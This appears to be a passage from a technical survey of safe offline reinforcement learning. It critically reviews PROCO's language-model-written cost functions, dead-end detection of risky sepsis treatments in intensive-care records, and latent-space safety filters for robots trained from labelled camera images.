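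The experiments support short simulations. Average cost rose from 0.60 with one simulated step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. The increase at five steps came almost entirely from the 12 navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. On the speed-limit tasks, longer simulations did little harm.

### What "will not degrade safety" covers

A third theorem makes no assumption about model error at all. It compares the safety values a method learns with and without PROCO. For every recorded state, the value with PROCO is either no higher than before or negative. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO "will not degrade safety performance due to underestimation of the safety value". (In their convention, an underestimate makes a state look too safe.)

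The theorem guarantees very little when the log contains no failures. In that case, the original method gives every recorded state the highest possible value, so no other estimate could be higher. The theorem would therefore hold for PROCO even if the language model's cost function missed every real hazard.

When the log does contain failures, the proof has a gap. It treats the expectile as a quantile, whose sign depends only on how many outcomes are negative. An expectile's sign also depends on how large the outcomes are. At τ = 0.9, outcomes of 1 and −12 give −0.3, so the state counts as doomed, but outcomes of 1 and −1 give 0.8, which counts as viable. So if a simulated step with a mildly negative value raises the estimate for a very bad state, an earlier state can switch from doomed to viable.

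The theorem is also about estimates at recorded states, and a policy can behave differently without those estimates becoming less cautious. Xue and colleagues go further in a remark on the theorem, where they write that the policy "will not perform worse in terms of safety", but their own results contradict this. They added PROCO to three methods: FISOR and LSPC, which aim never to fail, and CAPS, which was designed for limits on average cost. Cost fell in 48 of the 51 comparisons and rose in the other three. On Walker2d, it rose from 0.00 to 2.08 for LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS. On Hopper, it rose from 2.19 to 5.86 for LSPC, although that result varied widely between the three training runs.

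### Fewer violations and much less reward

The table gives averages over the 17 tasks. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the dataset and 1 to the highest.

| Method | Tasks safe | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

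A cost of 0.60 still means six unsafe steps per episode, mostly in the navigation tasks. FISOR with PROCO had no measured violations on two of the speed-limit tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, and earned about half the highest recorded reward on each.

On nine of the 17 tasks its reward was below 0.1, so the robot may have been careful or just inactive. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that cost alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. In their simulated car race, none of the policies they evaluated finished the route, and a lower cost largely meant that the car had travelled less far. Xue and colleagues don't report how far their robots moved.

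Part of the low reward comes from the tasks themselves. Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR with the violations left in the data, and nine of their tasks are among the 17. On those nine, FISOR had an average cost of 0.35 and a reward of 0.30, while FISOR with PROCO, trained without the violations, had a cost of 0.36 and a reward of 0.15. Both versions earned almost no reward in the tasks where a car has to press buttons. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that the written rule and the simulations can keep cost about as low as recorded failures do, with about half the reward.

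PROCO's average cost rose from 0.60 to about 0.75 when a tenth of the deleted unsafe data was restored. Xue and colleagues think this is because the policy partly imitates the data and so picks up some of the unsafe actions.

### What happens when the written rule is weaker

Several of the paper's experiments remove part of the procedure that produces or uses the written function. All of them use FISOR as the base method.

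| Version of PROCO | Tasks safe | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No request for over-marking | 10 | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checks against data | 8 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No simulated steps | 7 | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Function by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Function by DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The version without simulated steps only relabels the recorded states with the written function and then runs FISOR. This alone reduces the cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93 per cent of the total improvement. Adding the simulated steps halves the remaining cost. The quality of the written function therefore matters more than that of the dynamics model, at least on these tasks.

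Leaving out the request for over-marking raised the cost most where objects are easy to bump into. In Push2, the cost rose from 0.30 to 3.98 for one robot and from 0.04 to 3.00 for the other. The average cost fell as more rounds of feedback were allowed, from 1.35 with one round to 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten.

Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's values with those of an "oracle", a FISOR model trained on plenty of unsafe data. PROCO classified almost no states as viable that the oracle classified as doomed, so when the two disagreed, PROCO was almost always more cautious. However, the oracle's values are also learned estimates, and the policy can still reach states where neither model's estimates are reliable.

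These experiments test what happens when the cost function written from a correct description is less cautious or less carefully checked. None of them uses a wrong description.

### What a hundred unsafe samples can prove

Suppose the function recognises all 100 unsafe samples. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out the equivalent case for a medical trial in which no patient suffers an adverse event. With n independent patients, the highest rate of such events that is compatible with this result, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is

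1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 100 and α = 0.05, the limit is 2.95 per cent. The function could therefore miss about 3 per cent of unsafe states and still pass. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take almost 3,000 samples without a miss.

Even the 3 per cent limit holds only if the samples are independent, and PROCO's may not be, because consecutive moments of the same crash are nearly identical. If the 100 samples came from five crashes, and the function either recognised or missed each crash as a whole, there would be only five independent samples, and the limit would be 45 per cent.

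The formula also assumes that someone wrote the function before testing it on the samples. PROCO may test ten versions on the same 100 samples and keep the one that passes. The limit would be about 5 per cent for ten versions fixed in advance, and it is higher when each version is revised using the previous one's results. If no version passes within ten queries, PROCO uses the one that recognised the most unsafe samples, so training can use a function that is known to miss some of them.

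The limit also applies only to the kinds of failure that the samples represent. A kind that makes up 2 per cent of failures has a 13 per cent chance of being absent from 100 independent samples. A kind that never occurred during sampling will be absent, and the function could miss every instance of it. As with wrong labels for a barrier function, misses concentrated at one obstacle do more harm than misses scattered at random.

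A designer with no unsafe samples can't run this check. Xue and colleagues treat the samples as optional, but they kept 100 for every task in their main experiments. Their version without checks also drops the test on the safe data, which this designer could still run. The paper therefore has no result for a designer who has only a description and safe data.

### A hazard missing from the description

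If the designer of Push2 describes the hazards but forgets the pillars, the language model might still account for them, since the explanation of the observation mentions a pillar radar. If it doesn't, the check on the safe data won't reveal the omission, because the function can ignore the pillars and still reach 10 per cent by drawing a wider buffer around the hazards.

Unsafe samples that include pillar contacts would reveal the problem, but the feedback would not identify its cause. In the paper's examples, the feedback consists of the percentage of samples recognised and a request for a slightly more conservative function. That worked for Walker2d, where the speed threshold was only a little too high. Here, the same request would encourage an even wider buffer around the hazards. A person who looked at the missed samples would see at once that they were all next to pillars.

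Comparing several functions from the same language model may not help much either. In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn instructions about "what not to do" into Python functions for a robot's route planner. They tried six models on four tasks, such as keeping away from a hot fireplace or out of a security camera's view. Each model either worked every time or never did, and the smallest failed at every task. If mistakes are this consistent, several functions from one model are likely to contain the same mistake.

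A correct function can also still lead to an unsafe plan. The planner used by Seffo and colleagues represents the forbidden region by a cloud of sampled points instead of checking the function directly. With 1,000 points, it correctly reported that no route avoided the camera. With 100 points, the cloud had gaps, and the planner used them to plan a route through the camera's view.

The function can't cover some hazards because, as Xue and colleagues note, it can use only what the observation contains or implies. If the robot can't sense that a floor is slippery, the language model can't turn even a perfectly accurate description of slippery floors into a function that detects them. PROCO also can't yet work from camera images, because the vision models that Xue and colleagues considered could not write accurate enough functions for images, and asking such a model to judge every recorded image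 would cost too much.

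## Hospital records: learning which treatments to avoid from recorded deaths

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have no agreed line between safe and unsafe states, whereas a robot's designer can usually say how close to an obstacle is too close. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets the line at a blood lactate level of 8.5 mmol/L, but lists this choice among its limitations because levels above 2 already count as abnormal and levels above 4 are associated with much higher mortality.

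*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) specifies only one failure, a recorded death, so nobody has to set a boundary between safe and unsafe patient states. Its method, *dead-end discovery*, works backward from deaths in past intensive-care records to the states and treatments that came before. It flags treatments to avoid instead of recommending the best one. This takes less evidence, because records can show many bad outcomes after one treatment without showing which treatment is best.

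### Dead-ends when outcomes are partly chance

A patient's next state is partly random, so most states are neither safe nor hopeless. Fatemi and colleagues call a state a *dead-end* if death follows with probability 1 whatever treatments the patient receives. This is the equivalent of a doomed state when transitions are random. In a *rescue* state, some course of treatment leads to recovery with probability 1. A patient with a 1% chance of survival under the best care is in neither kind of state. A never-fail guarantee could cover only rescue states, and probably few patients with sepsis are in one.

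Two value functions cover the states in between. Q_D comes from a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. Q_R comes from a reward of +1 when the patient recovers. Neither uses a discount, so a distant death counts as much as an immediate one. If the patient receives treatment a in state s and the best possible care afterwards,

−Q_D(s, a) = the probability of death, and Q_R(s, a) = the probability of recovery.

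In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. If every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so an exact calculation would need only one. Fatemi and colleagues learn both because separately trained networks make different mistakes. They raise a flag only when both networks indicate danger.

### A cap on risky treatments

Suppose 100 patients in the same state receive the same treatment. Ten die immediately, 50 enter a dead-end, and 40 reach a state from which one in four will die even with the best care. At least 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 of the 100 will die, so −Q_D is 0.7.

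The *security condition* limits how often a policy may choose such a treatment. If the treatment leads straight to death or to a dead-end with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. Here λ is 0.6, so the limit is 0.4. Computing λ directly would require a list of all the dead-ends, but Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy meets the condition if it obeys

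π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

In the example this cap is 0.3. It is stricter than necessary because −Q_D also counts the ten patients who die later despite the best care. Counting such deaths can only tighten the cap, so it is never too loose.

The condition still permits a lot of harm. Suppose one treatment leads to a dead-end half the time and another carries no risk. A policy that chooses each half the time satisfies the condition, yet it sends a quarter of the patients into a dead-end. If those who avoid it face the same choice at each later decision, 94 per cent of all patients are in a dead-end after ten decisions. Once a patient is in a dead-end, every cap is zero, so no policy can satisfy the condition.

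### Flags in the records of 19,611 patients

Fatemi and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Of 19,611 adults with sepsis, 1,881 died (9.6 per cent). Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 44 measurements per step. The 25 possible treatments combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The results come from 2,942 patients whose records were not used in training.

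A dead-end has a Q_D of −1 in theory, but Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated the patients who died from those who survived. A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R at most 0.75, and a yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. For a state, they apply the same thresholds to the median over all 25 treatments rather than the maximum, because the highest estimate is the most likely to be wrong. A red flag on a state therefore means that at least 13 of the 25 treatments have an estimated death risk of 25 per cent or more. One of the others might still save the patient, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead-ends. The 25 per cent also isn't quite a probability, because every training batch of 64 steps included two extra fatal ones, which made deaths more common in training than in the records.

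| Hours before the record ends | Red-flagged states, patients who died (%) | Red-flagged states, survivors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

False alarms were rare, but about 60 per cent of the patients who died still had neither a red nor a yellow flag four hours before their records ended.

### Did the treatments cause the decline?

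Twenty-four hours before the end of the record, 12.2 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, compared with 0.6 per cent for survivors. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the flagged treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival. The flags alone don't support this, because Q_D measures the patient's total risk of death, including the risk from the illness. If a patient has a 40 per cent risk of death under every treatment, every treatment gets a flag.

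A gap between the treatment given and a safer alternative would be better evidence of harm. Fatemi and colleagues looked for such a gap around the time of each patient's first flag in 151 patients, 74 of whom died. The treatments given scored worse than the five most secure options, both for patients who died and for survivors.

In Fatemi and colleagues' results, the estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, as use of vasopressors and fluids rose steeply. The researchers describe this as deterioration detected "ahead of observed clinical interventions", but the doctors had apparently noticed it too. The network that builds the state also receives the previous treatment as input, so a sudden increase in dose could lower the estimate simply because doctors tend to increase doses when they are worried.

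Large doses might have harmed these patients, or doctors might have given large doses to patients who were already getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that treatment played a part, because patients who died and patients who survived had similar values and organ-failure scores before the flag. But the two groups could still have differed in some unrecorded way that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, a problem called *confounding*.

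For example, suppose 100 severe and 100 mild cases look identical in the records. A drug lowers the death rate from 60 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. Doctors can tell the cases apart at the bedside, and they give the drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 patients who receive it, 41 die, compared with 20 of the 100 who don't, so the drug looks about twice as dangerous as no drug even though it lowers the death rate in both groups.

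An exact calculation from these records would cap the drug at 0.59 and withholding it at 0.80. The correct caps for a patient of unknown severity are 0.725 for the drug and 0.65 for withholding it, so the calculation ranks the two options in the wrong order. More records of the same kind wouldn't help because, as with the log of gentle braking, the same data could come from a world where the drug helps or one where it kills.

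Long time steps can hide severity even when the hospital measured it. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the third hour and a doctor starts a vasopressor at once, the four-hour average may conceal the collapse that prompted the drug. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable sepsis policies. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that policies trained on data forced into fixed intervals did significantly worse when deployed in a diabetes simulator, and that standard retrospective evaluation could miss the drop. Fatemi and colleagues tested their method only retrospectively, and they didn't try it on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice.

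### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to give earlier warnings. Their networks learn the whole distribution of a treatment's outcomes rather than only the expected outcome. The flags depend on the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of that distribution. The CVaR is never higher than the ordinary average, so using it in the cap is at least as strict. Killian and colleagues also added the conservative Q-learning penalty on unrecorded treatments.

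They tested this on 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, using one-hour steps. Flags came about 10 hours earlier on average than with the original method. But survivors' flags also came earlier by a similar amount, as would happen with any more sensitive alarm.

A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which compares correct and false alarms across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The original method scored 0.663 and the extended one 0.791.

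It is doubtful that this gain comes from attention to the worst outcomes. There are only two outcomes here, death (−1) and survival (0), so if the probability of death is p,

CVaR = −min(1, p/α).

With α = 0.1, a 5 per cent risk gives a CVaR of −0.5, and any risk of 10 per cent or more gives −1. In an exact calculation, the CVaR therefore ranks patients in the same order as the ordinary risk does up to 10 per cent and doesn't distinguish between them above that, so it acts as a stricter threshold. It could also forbid all 25 treatments for a patient whose risk is at least 10 per cent whatever the doctor does.

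The better score must therefore come mainly from more accurate estimates. Killian and colleagues' separate tests fit this explanation. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised the score to 0.769, about four fifths of the total gain, and learning the distribution without the penalty raised it to 0.774.

### What a recorded death leaves out

Death is easier to identify than a dangerous lactate level, but patients and doctors want to avoid other outcomes too. Fatemi and colleagues count discharge from intensive care as recovery, so a patient who leaves with failed kidneys counts the same as one who leaves healthy. Their method therefore does not penalize a treatment for damaging the kidneys if the patient survives.

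Some patients also die after the record ends. Fatemi and colleagues count deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, and the mortality rate in their data is 9.6 per cent. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses MIMIC-III but counts deaths up to 90 days after the hospital stay, and its rate is 23 to 24 per cent. The two groups of patients may differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how many deaths the 48-hour limit misses. If the records miss half the deaths that follow a treatment, a true risk of 40 per cent looks like 20 per cent, and the cap rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

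Taking later deaths into account can change which treatments look good. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies for pain and sedation drugs. One was trained only to reduce pain, and the other was also trained to prevent deaths within 30 days of discharge. The doses that the pain-only policy favoured were associated with higher mortality.

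The records can also make a state look more hopeless than it is. Fatemi and colleagues place "death" at the last entry for a patient who died, which may be when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment. In one of their three case histories, the family asked for comfort care only, and the patient died shortly afterwards. If doctors always stop treatment in a certain state, every record from that state ends in death, and the algorithm classifies it as a dead-end even if some patients would have recovered. Flagging the state could then encourage doctors to keep stopping treatment. Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use the method on its own to exclude patients from treatment.

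Researchers still disagree about relying on death alone. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* rewards a policy only for discharge alive and penalises it only for death. According to *medR* (2026), this signal is too noisy, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, the policy trained only on mortality had the lowest return. *medR* instead rewards improvements in the patient's measurements and uses mortality to judge whether the reward works. The designer must then decide how much each measurement matters, which was also the difficulty with lactate.

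### The guarantee when the values are estimates

Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap still enforces the security condition with an estimated Q_D if three things hold:

- The estimate is exactly −1 in every dead-end.
- It is never positive.
- Everywhere else, it is no higher than the value that one more update would give, using the true transition probabilities.

They also work out that if the network scores dead-ends at −(1 − ε) instead of −1, the limit on a risky treatment weakens from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. For a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end, the limit is 20 per cent if the network scores dead-ends at −1, but 60 per cent if it scores them at −0.5.

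The condition on updates is the hardest to satisfy. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimated values violate it, and they trained their networks with a standard method that has no special protection against overrating treatments missing from the data. Starting every entry in a table of values at −1 would satisfy the condition, but any treatment that nobody had tried in a state would then count as certain death. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (2026) points out that a lack of data on a rarely given treatment does not make it unsafe.

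Confounding undermines the same condition, because training uses the transition probabilities in the records instead of the true ones. If the records understate a treatment's risk by at most u, subtracting u from its cap restores the guarantee. In the drug example, withholding the drug has a true risk of 35 per cent and a recorded risk of 20 per cent, so u would have to be at least 0.15. That number can't be worked out from the records, so it would have to come from a clinical trial or from doctors who know how they chose which patients to treat.

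## Failures labelled in camera images: safety filters inside a learned world model

A spill is easy to recognise in a photograph but much harder to define with a formula, which would have to describe a soft bag, the sweets inside it and the gripper that holds it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore ask people only to label camera images as failure or not. Their *latent safety filter* learns from recordings how the system behaves and which states make failure unavoidable.

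### From labelled images to a filter

The method starts with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. Its *encoder* compresses the current camera images and the robot's position readings into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, or code, written z. Its *transition model* predicts the next code from the current code and an action. Training needs only recorded images and actions, so nobody has to specify by hand how an object such as a bag of sweets moves.

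The labels train a failure classifier ℓ(z) with a loss that pushes its output to at least δ on the codes of safe images and at most −δ on the codes of failures. The same kind of loss trains a barrier function on labelled states, but here the classifier serves only as the margin function, and the discounted recursion computes the states from which failure is unavoidable.

A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the recursion approximately by trial and error inside the world model. Each simulated run starts from the code of a recorded image and, in the paper's car experiment, lasts only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the data. If the model predicts several possible next codes, the recursion uses their average value. As in FISOR, an action can therefore count as safe even though it sometimes leads to failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several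 predictions as a more cautious alternative.

At run time, the filter predicts the code that would follow the proposed action. If that code's value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real robot), the action goes ahead. Otherwise a *fallback policy*, trained together with V to keep the value as high as possible, takes over.

### A car, two red blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car moving at constant speed past a round obstacle, where they could compute the correct classification of each state. They trained on 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter wrongly passed 0.3 per cent of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1 per cent. A network given the car's true position, dynamics and margin function did about as well, wrongly passing 1.1 per cent and wrongly rejecting 0.8 per cent. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, the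 fallback policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for the better-informed network. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as doomed if the car could escape only by turning right, much as a log of only gentle braking leads to a longer estimate of stopping distance.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, while V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a block toppled from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. A filter trained to estimate the risk of failure, using the same world model, still let blocks fall in 28 per cent of runs.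 A stricter threshold lowered this to 22 per cent, but the robot then lifted the green block safely in only 8 per cent of runs. The world model also learned from the task policy's attempts in the simulator, so this experiment was not strictly offline.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The dataset had 1,300 recordings, all labelled by hand, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful grasps and 150 showed spills. A policy that picked the bag up by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. A better policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

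The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had only learned how a Skittles bag behaves. They claim no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. They add that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

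### Too few failures to learn from

If the classifier misses a failure, the specified failure set omits it, and so does the value function. The classifier can miss failures because it has too few examples of them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured this on the same kind of car. They combined 1,000 expert recordings that never entered a doomed state with a varying number of random recordings, some of which included crashes.

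With no random recordings, the classifier's accuracy was 82 per cent, but the filter's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on viable states and on doomed ones, was 50 per cent, the same as if it had called every state viable. Balanced accuracy rose to 84 per cent with 50 random recordings and 97 per cent with 500. The extra recordings improved both the world model and the classifier, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. But it suggests that classifier accuracy is a poor predictor of the filter's quality.

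### Yes-or-no labels give a filter no direction

Even a classifier that labels every image correctly can make a poor margin function. It learns to give nearly all safe images one score and nearly all failures another, with a jump in between. The value function built on it is almost flat until failure is close, so a gentle lift and a violent one score the same. A filter designed to change an action as little as possible therefore can't use the scores to choose a correction. Such a *saturated* margin is good enough for switching to a fallback policy at the last moment, but not for correcting an action smoothly.

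Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate the steepness of the value function to that of the margin. Let L_ℓ be the most that ℓ can change per unit of distance between states, L_V the same for V, and L_f the most by which one time step can multiply the distance between two states. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max( 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) ).

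With γ = 0.99, the condition allows the distance between two nearby states to grow by at most about 1 per cent per step. The bound shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function. The paper concludes the converse, that smooth barrier functions require smooth margins, but the evidence that steep margins cause trouble comes from the experiments.

The repair needs no new labels. During training, the method draws straight lines between the codes of safe and failed images and penalises the margin function if its slope along them differs from a chosen value. On a simulated car, this cut the margin's largest jump between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and classification remained as accurate as before. The filter then samples thousands of possible actions and, among those whose value stays high enough, picks the one closest to the proposed action.

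A second change is to train the value function V on an equal mixture of actions from the fallback policy and the task policy. If V is trained only on the fallback policy's cautious actions, it is unreliable for the task policy's actions, which it has to evaluate. Without the mixture, the filter behaved erratically on a real robot and spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials.

The full method was then tested on the bag of Skittles, with 60 trials for each filter. Without a filter, the robot spilled in 62 per cent of trials and succeeded in 38 per cent. With any of the filters, it spilled nothing. The switching filter and the smooth filter with a saturated margin both stalled in 62 per cent of trials, so they succeeded no more often than the unfiltered policy. Replacing the saturated margin with the smooth one cut stalls to 20 per cent and raised successes to 80 per cent, with no measurable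 change in safety.

The slope is measured between codes, not in centimetres between a sweet and the edge of the bag. A designer who thinks the labels are slightly off therefore cannot add a margin of known physical size, though this was possible with the misplaced wall. The paper claims no formal guarantee.

### When a safe scene and an unsafe one share a code

A filter that receives only codes cannot distinguish two scenes with the same code. Sometimes scenes share a code because the camera doesn't record the difference between them. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera supplied the failure labels. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it received only ordinary colour images,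 but lifted it every time when it also received infrared images.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. A classifier using the codes of the colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, but mostly because overheating was rare. Its balanced accuracy was 63 per cent.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only colour images but learned to predict infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. Colour images still did not show temperature, and the filter still intervened at widely varying temperatures, often too early. The training had apparently improved the model's predictions of what lifting does. The filter trained on colour images alone had also often intervened early, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the heat.

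In other cases, the image contains the important fact but the encoder drops it. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that must balance a pole and stay on its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but not the cart's position or speed. In two simulated runs, the encoder's codes and the actions were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The model of the codes made no errors that could have served as a warning, and no monitor that receives only codes and actions could distinguish the two runs.

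The paper also proves what a barrier function on codes can guarantee when less is missing. Let h be the true safety of a state, with failure below zero. Let D be the most by which h can drop from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state with the same code. Let m be the largest error in the predicted motion of the code, L the steepness of the barrier function and α the rate in its inequality. If the barrier function satisfies the inequality in the learned model and never overstates safety at the reference states, then

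h ≥ −(Lm/α + D)

at all times, for trajectories that start where the barrier function is at least −Lm/α. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the designer can subtract both terms from the barrier function, provided that the result still satisfies the inequality. Earlier work charged explicitly only for m.

Allowing only for m can be badly misleading. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 small encoders for the cart in the usual way and 30 with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the code. The requirement cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. The bound then left some usable region for 29 of the 30 encoders, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that passed a basic driving test. Yet the encoders with the requirement had a higher average prediction error, 1.29 against 0.96. In actual runs, the cart stayed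 on its track with 59 of the 60 encoders, so the requirement mainly affected what could be shown about them. The estimates of D also come from samples of the true state, so they are not a guarantee on their own.

### Calibration turns missing information into refusals

A designer can limit how often a filter accepts a failure even if the filter's codes are poor. Kim and colleagues showed this with a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only after it has happened. Over half of the actions that caused a spill had a predicted failure probability below 20 per cent.

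*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from known failures. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and aimed to accept at most 12 per cent of new ones. Suppose the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities, and the filter accepts only actions that score below it. If the new spill and the recorded ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information, the new spill is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most 6/51, or 11.8 per cent. This bound is an average over possible calibration sets and new spills, and it holds however bad the predictions are.

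A filter that relies on worse predictions blocks more harmless actions. The threshold was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with a touch sensor added. Both filters let the robot spill in 14 per cent of 50 trials with full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 per cent.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many of these refusals the code makes necessary. They group similar codes and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, the filter can block the hazard only by refusing all ten. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. To block every recorded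 hazard, the filter must refuse at least this share of the safe recorded actions, and it refuses exactly this share if it refuses only the cells with hazards.

In the test, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. The networks receive the ball's position and velocity directly, but the block appears only in the images. Each action is a series of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball hits anything during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The paper compares three uses of the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, helping to train the world model itself, and training a separate encoder that only the filter uses. Each filter's threshold is calibrated to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards.

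| Where the labels enter | Overlap (%) | Safe actions refused (%) | Block hazards accepted (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on top | 96–97 | 30 | 15 | 39 |
| World model's training | 94–96 | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate encoder | 44–46 | 16 | 3 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the separate encoder, 6 per cent ended against a wall and 1 per cent against the block.

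The trained filters refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85, 80 and 37 per cent, and the separate encoder still did much better than the others. The comparison covers one maze and one world model.

The column for block hazards shows that a low average error rate can hide a high rate for a particular hazard. The filter with the classifier on top accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazards, as intended, but 15 per cent of those caused by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. The filter with the separate encoder did so in 86 per cent of pairs.

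The guarantee also covers only a single action. From a state where braking still works, the filter accepts a hazardous action with probability at most 2 per cent. About 17 per cent of the recorded actions were hazardous, so for similar actions the bound allows a failure rate of roughly 0.34 per cent per action, which can add up to 20 per cent over an episode of 60 actions. The guarantee applies only to random actions like those in the log, and Mootz and colleagues leave actions proposed by a planner to future work.

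The experiment incidentally tests the effect of wrong training labels. All the networks learned from an earlier set of labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, while the evaluation used the corrected set. The calibrated filters still accepted only about 2 per cent of the hazards. Correct calibration labels can therefore make up for some mistakes in the training labels, probably with more refusals, although the paper does not report how many labels changed. However, if people label a hazard as safe in the calibration data, it contributes no score to the threshold, and the bound does not cover it.

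### When the world model invents an escape

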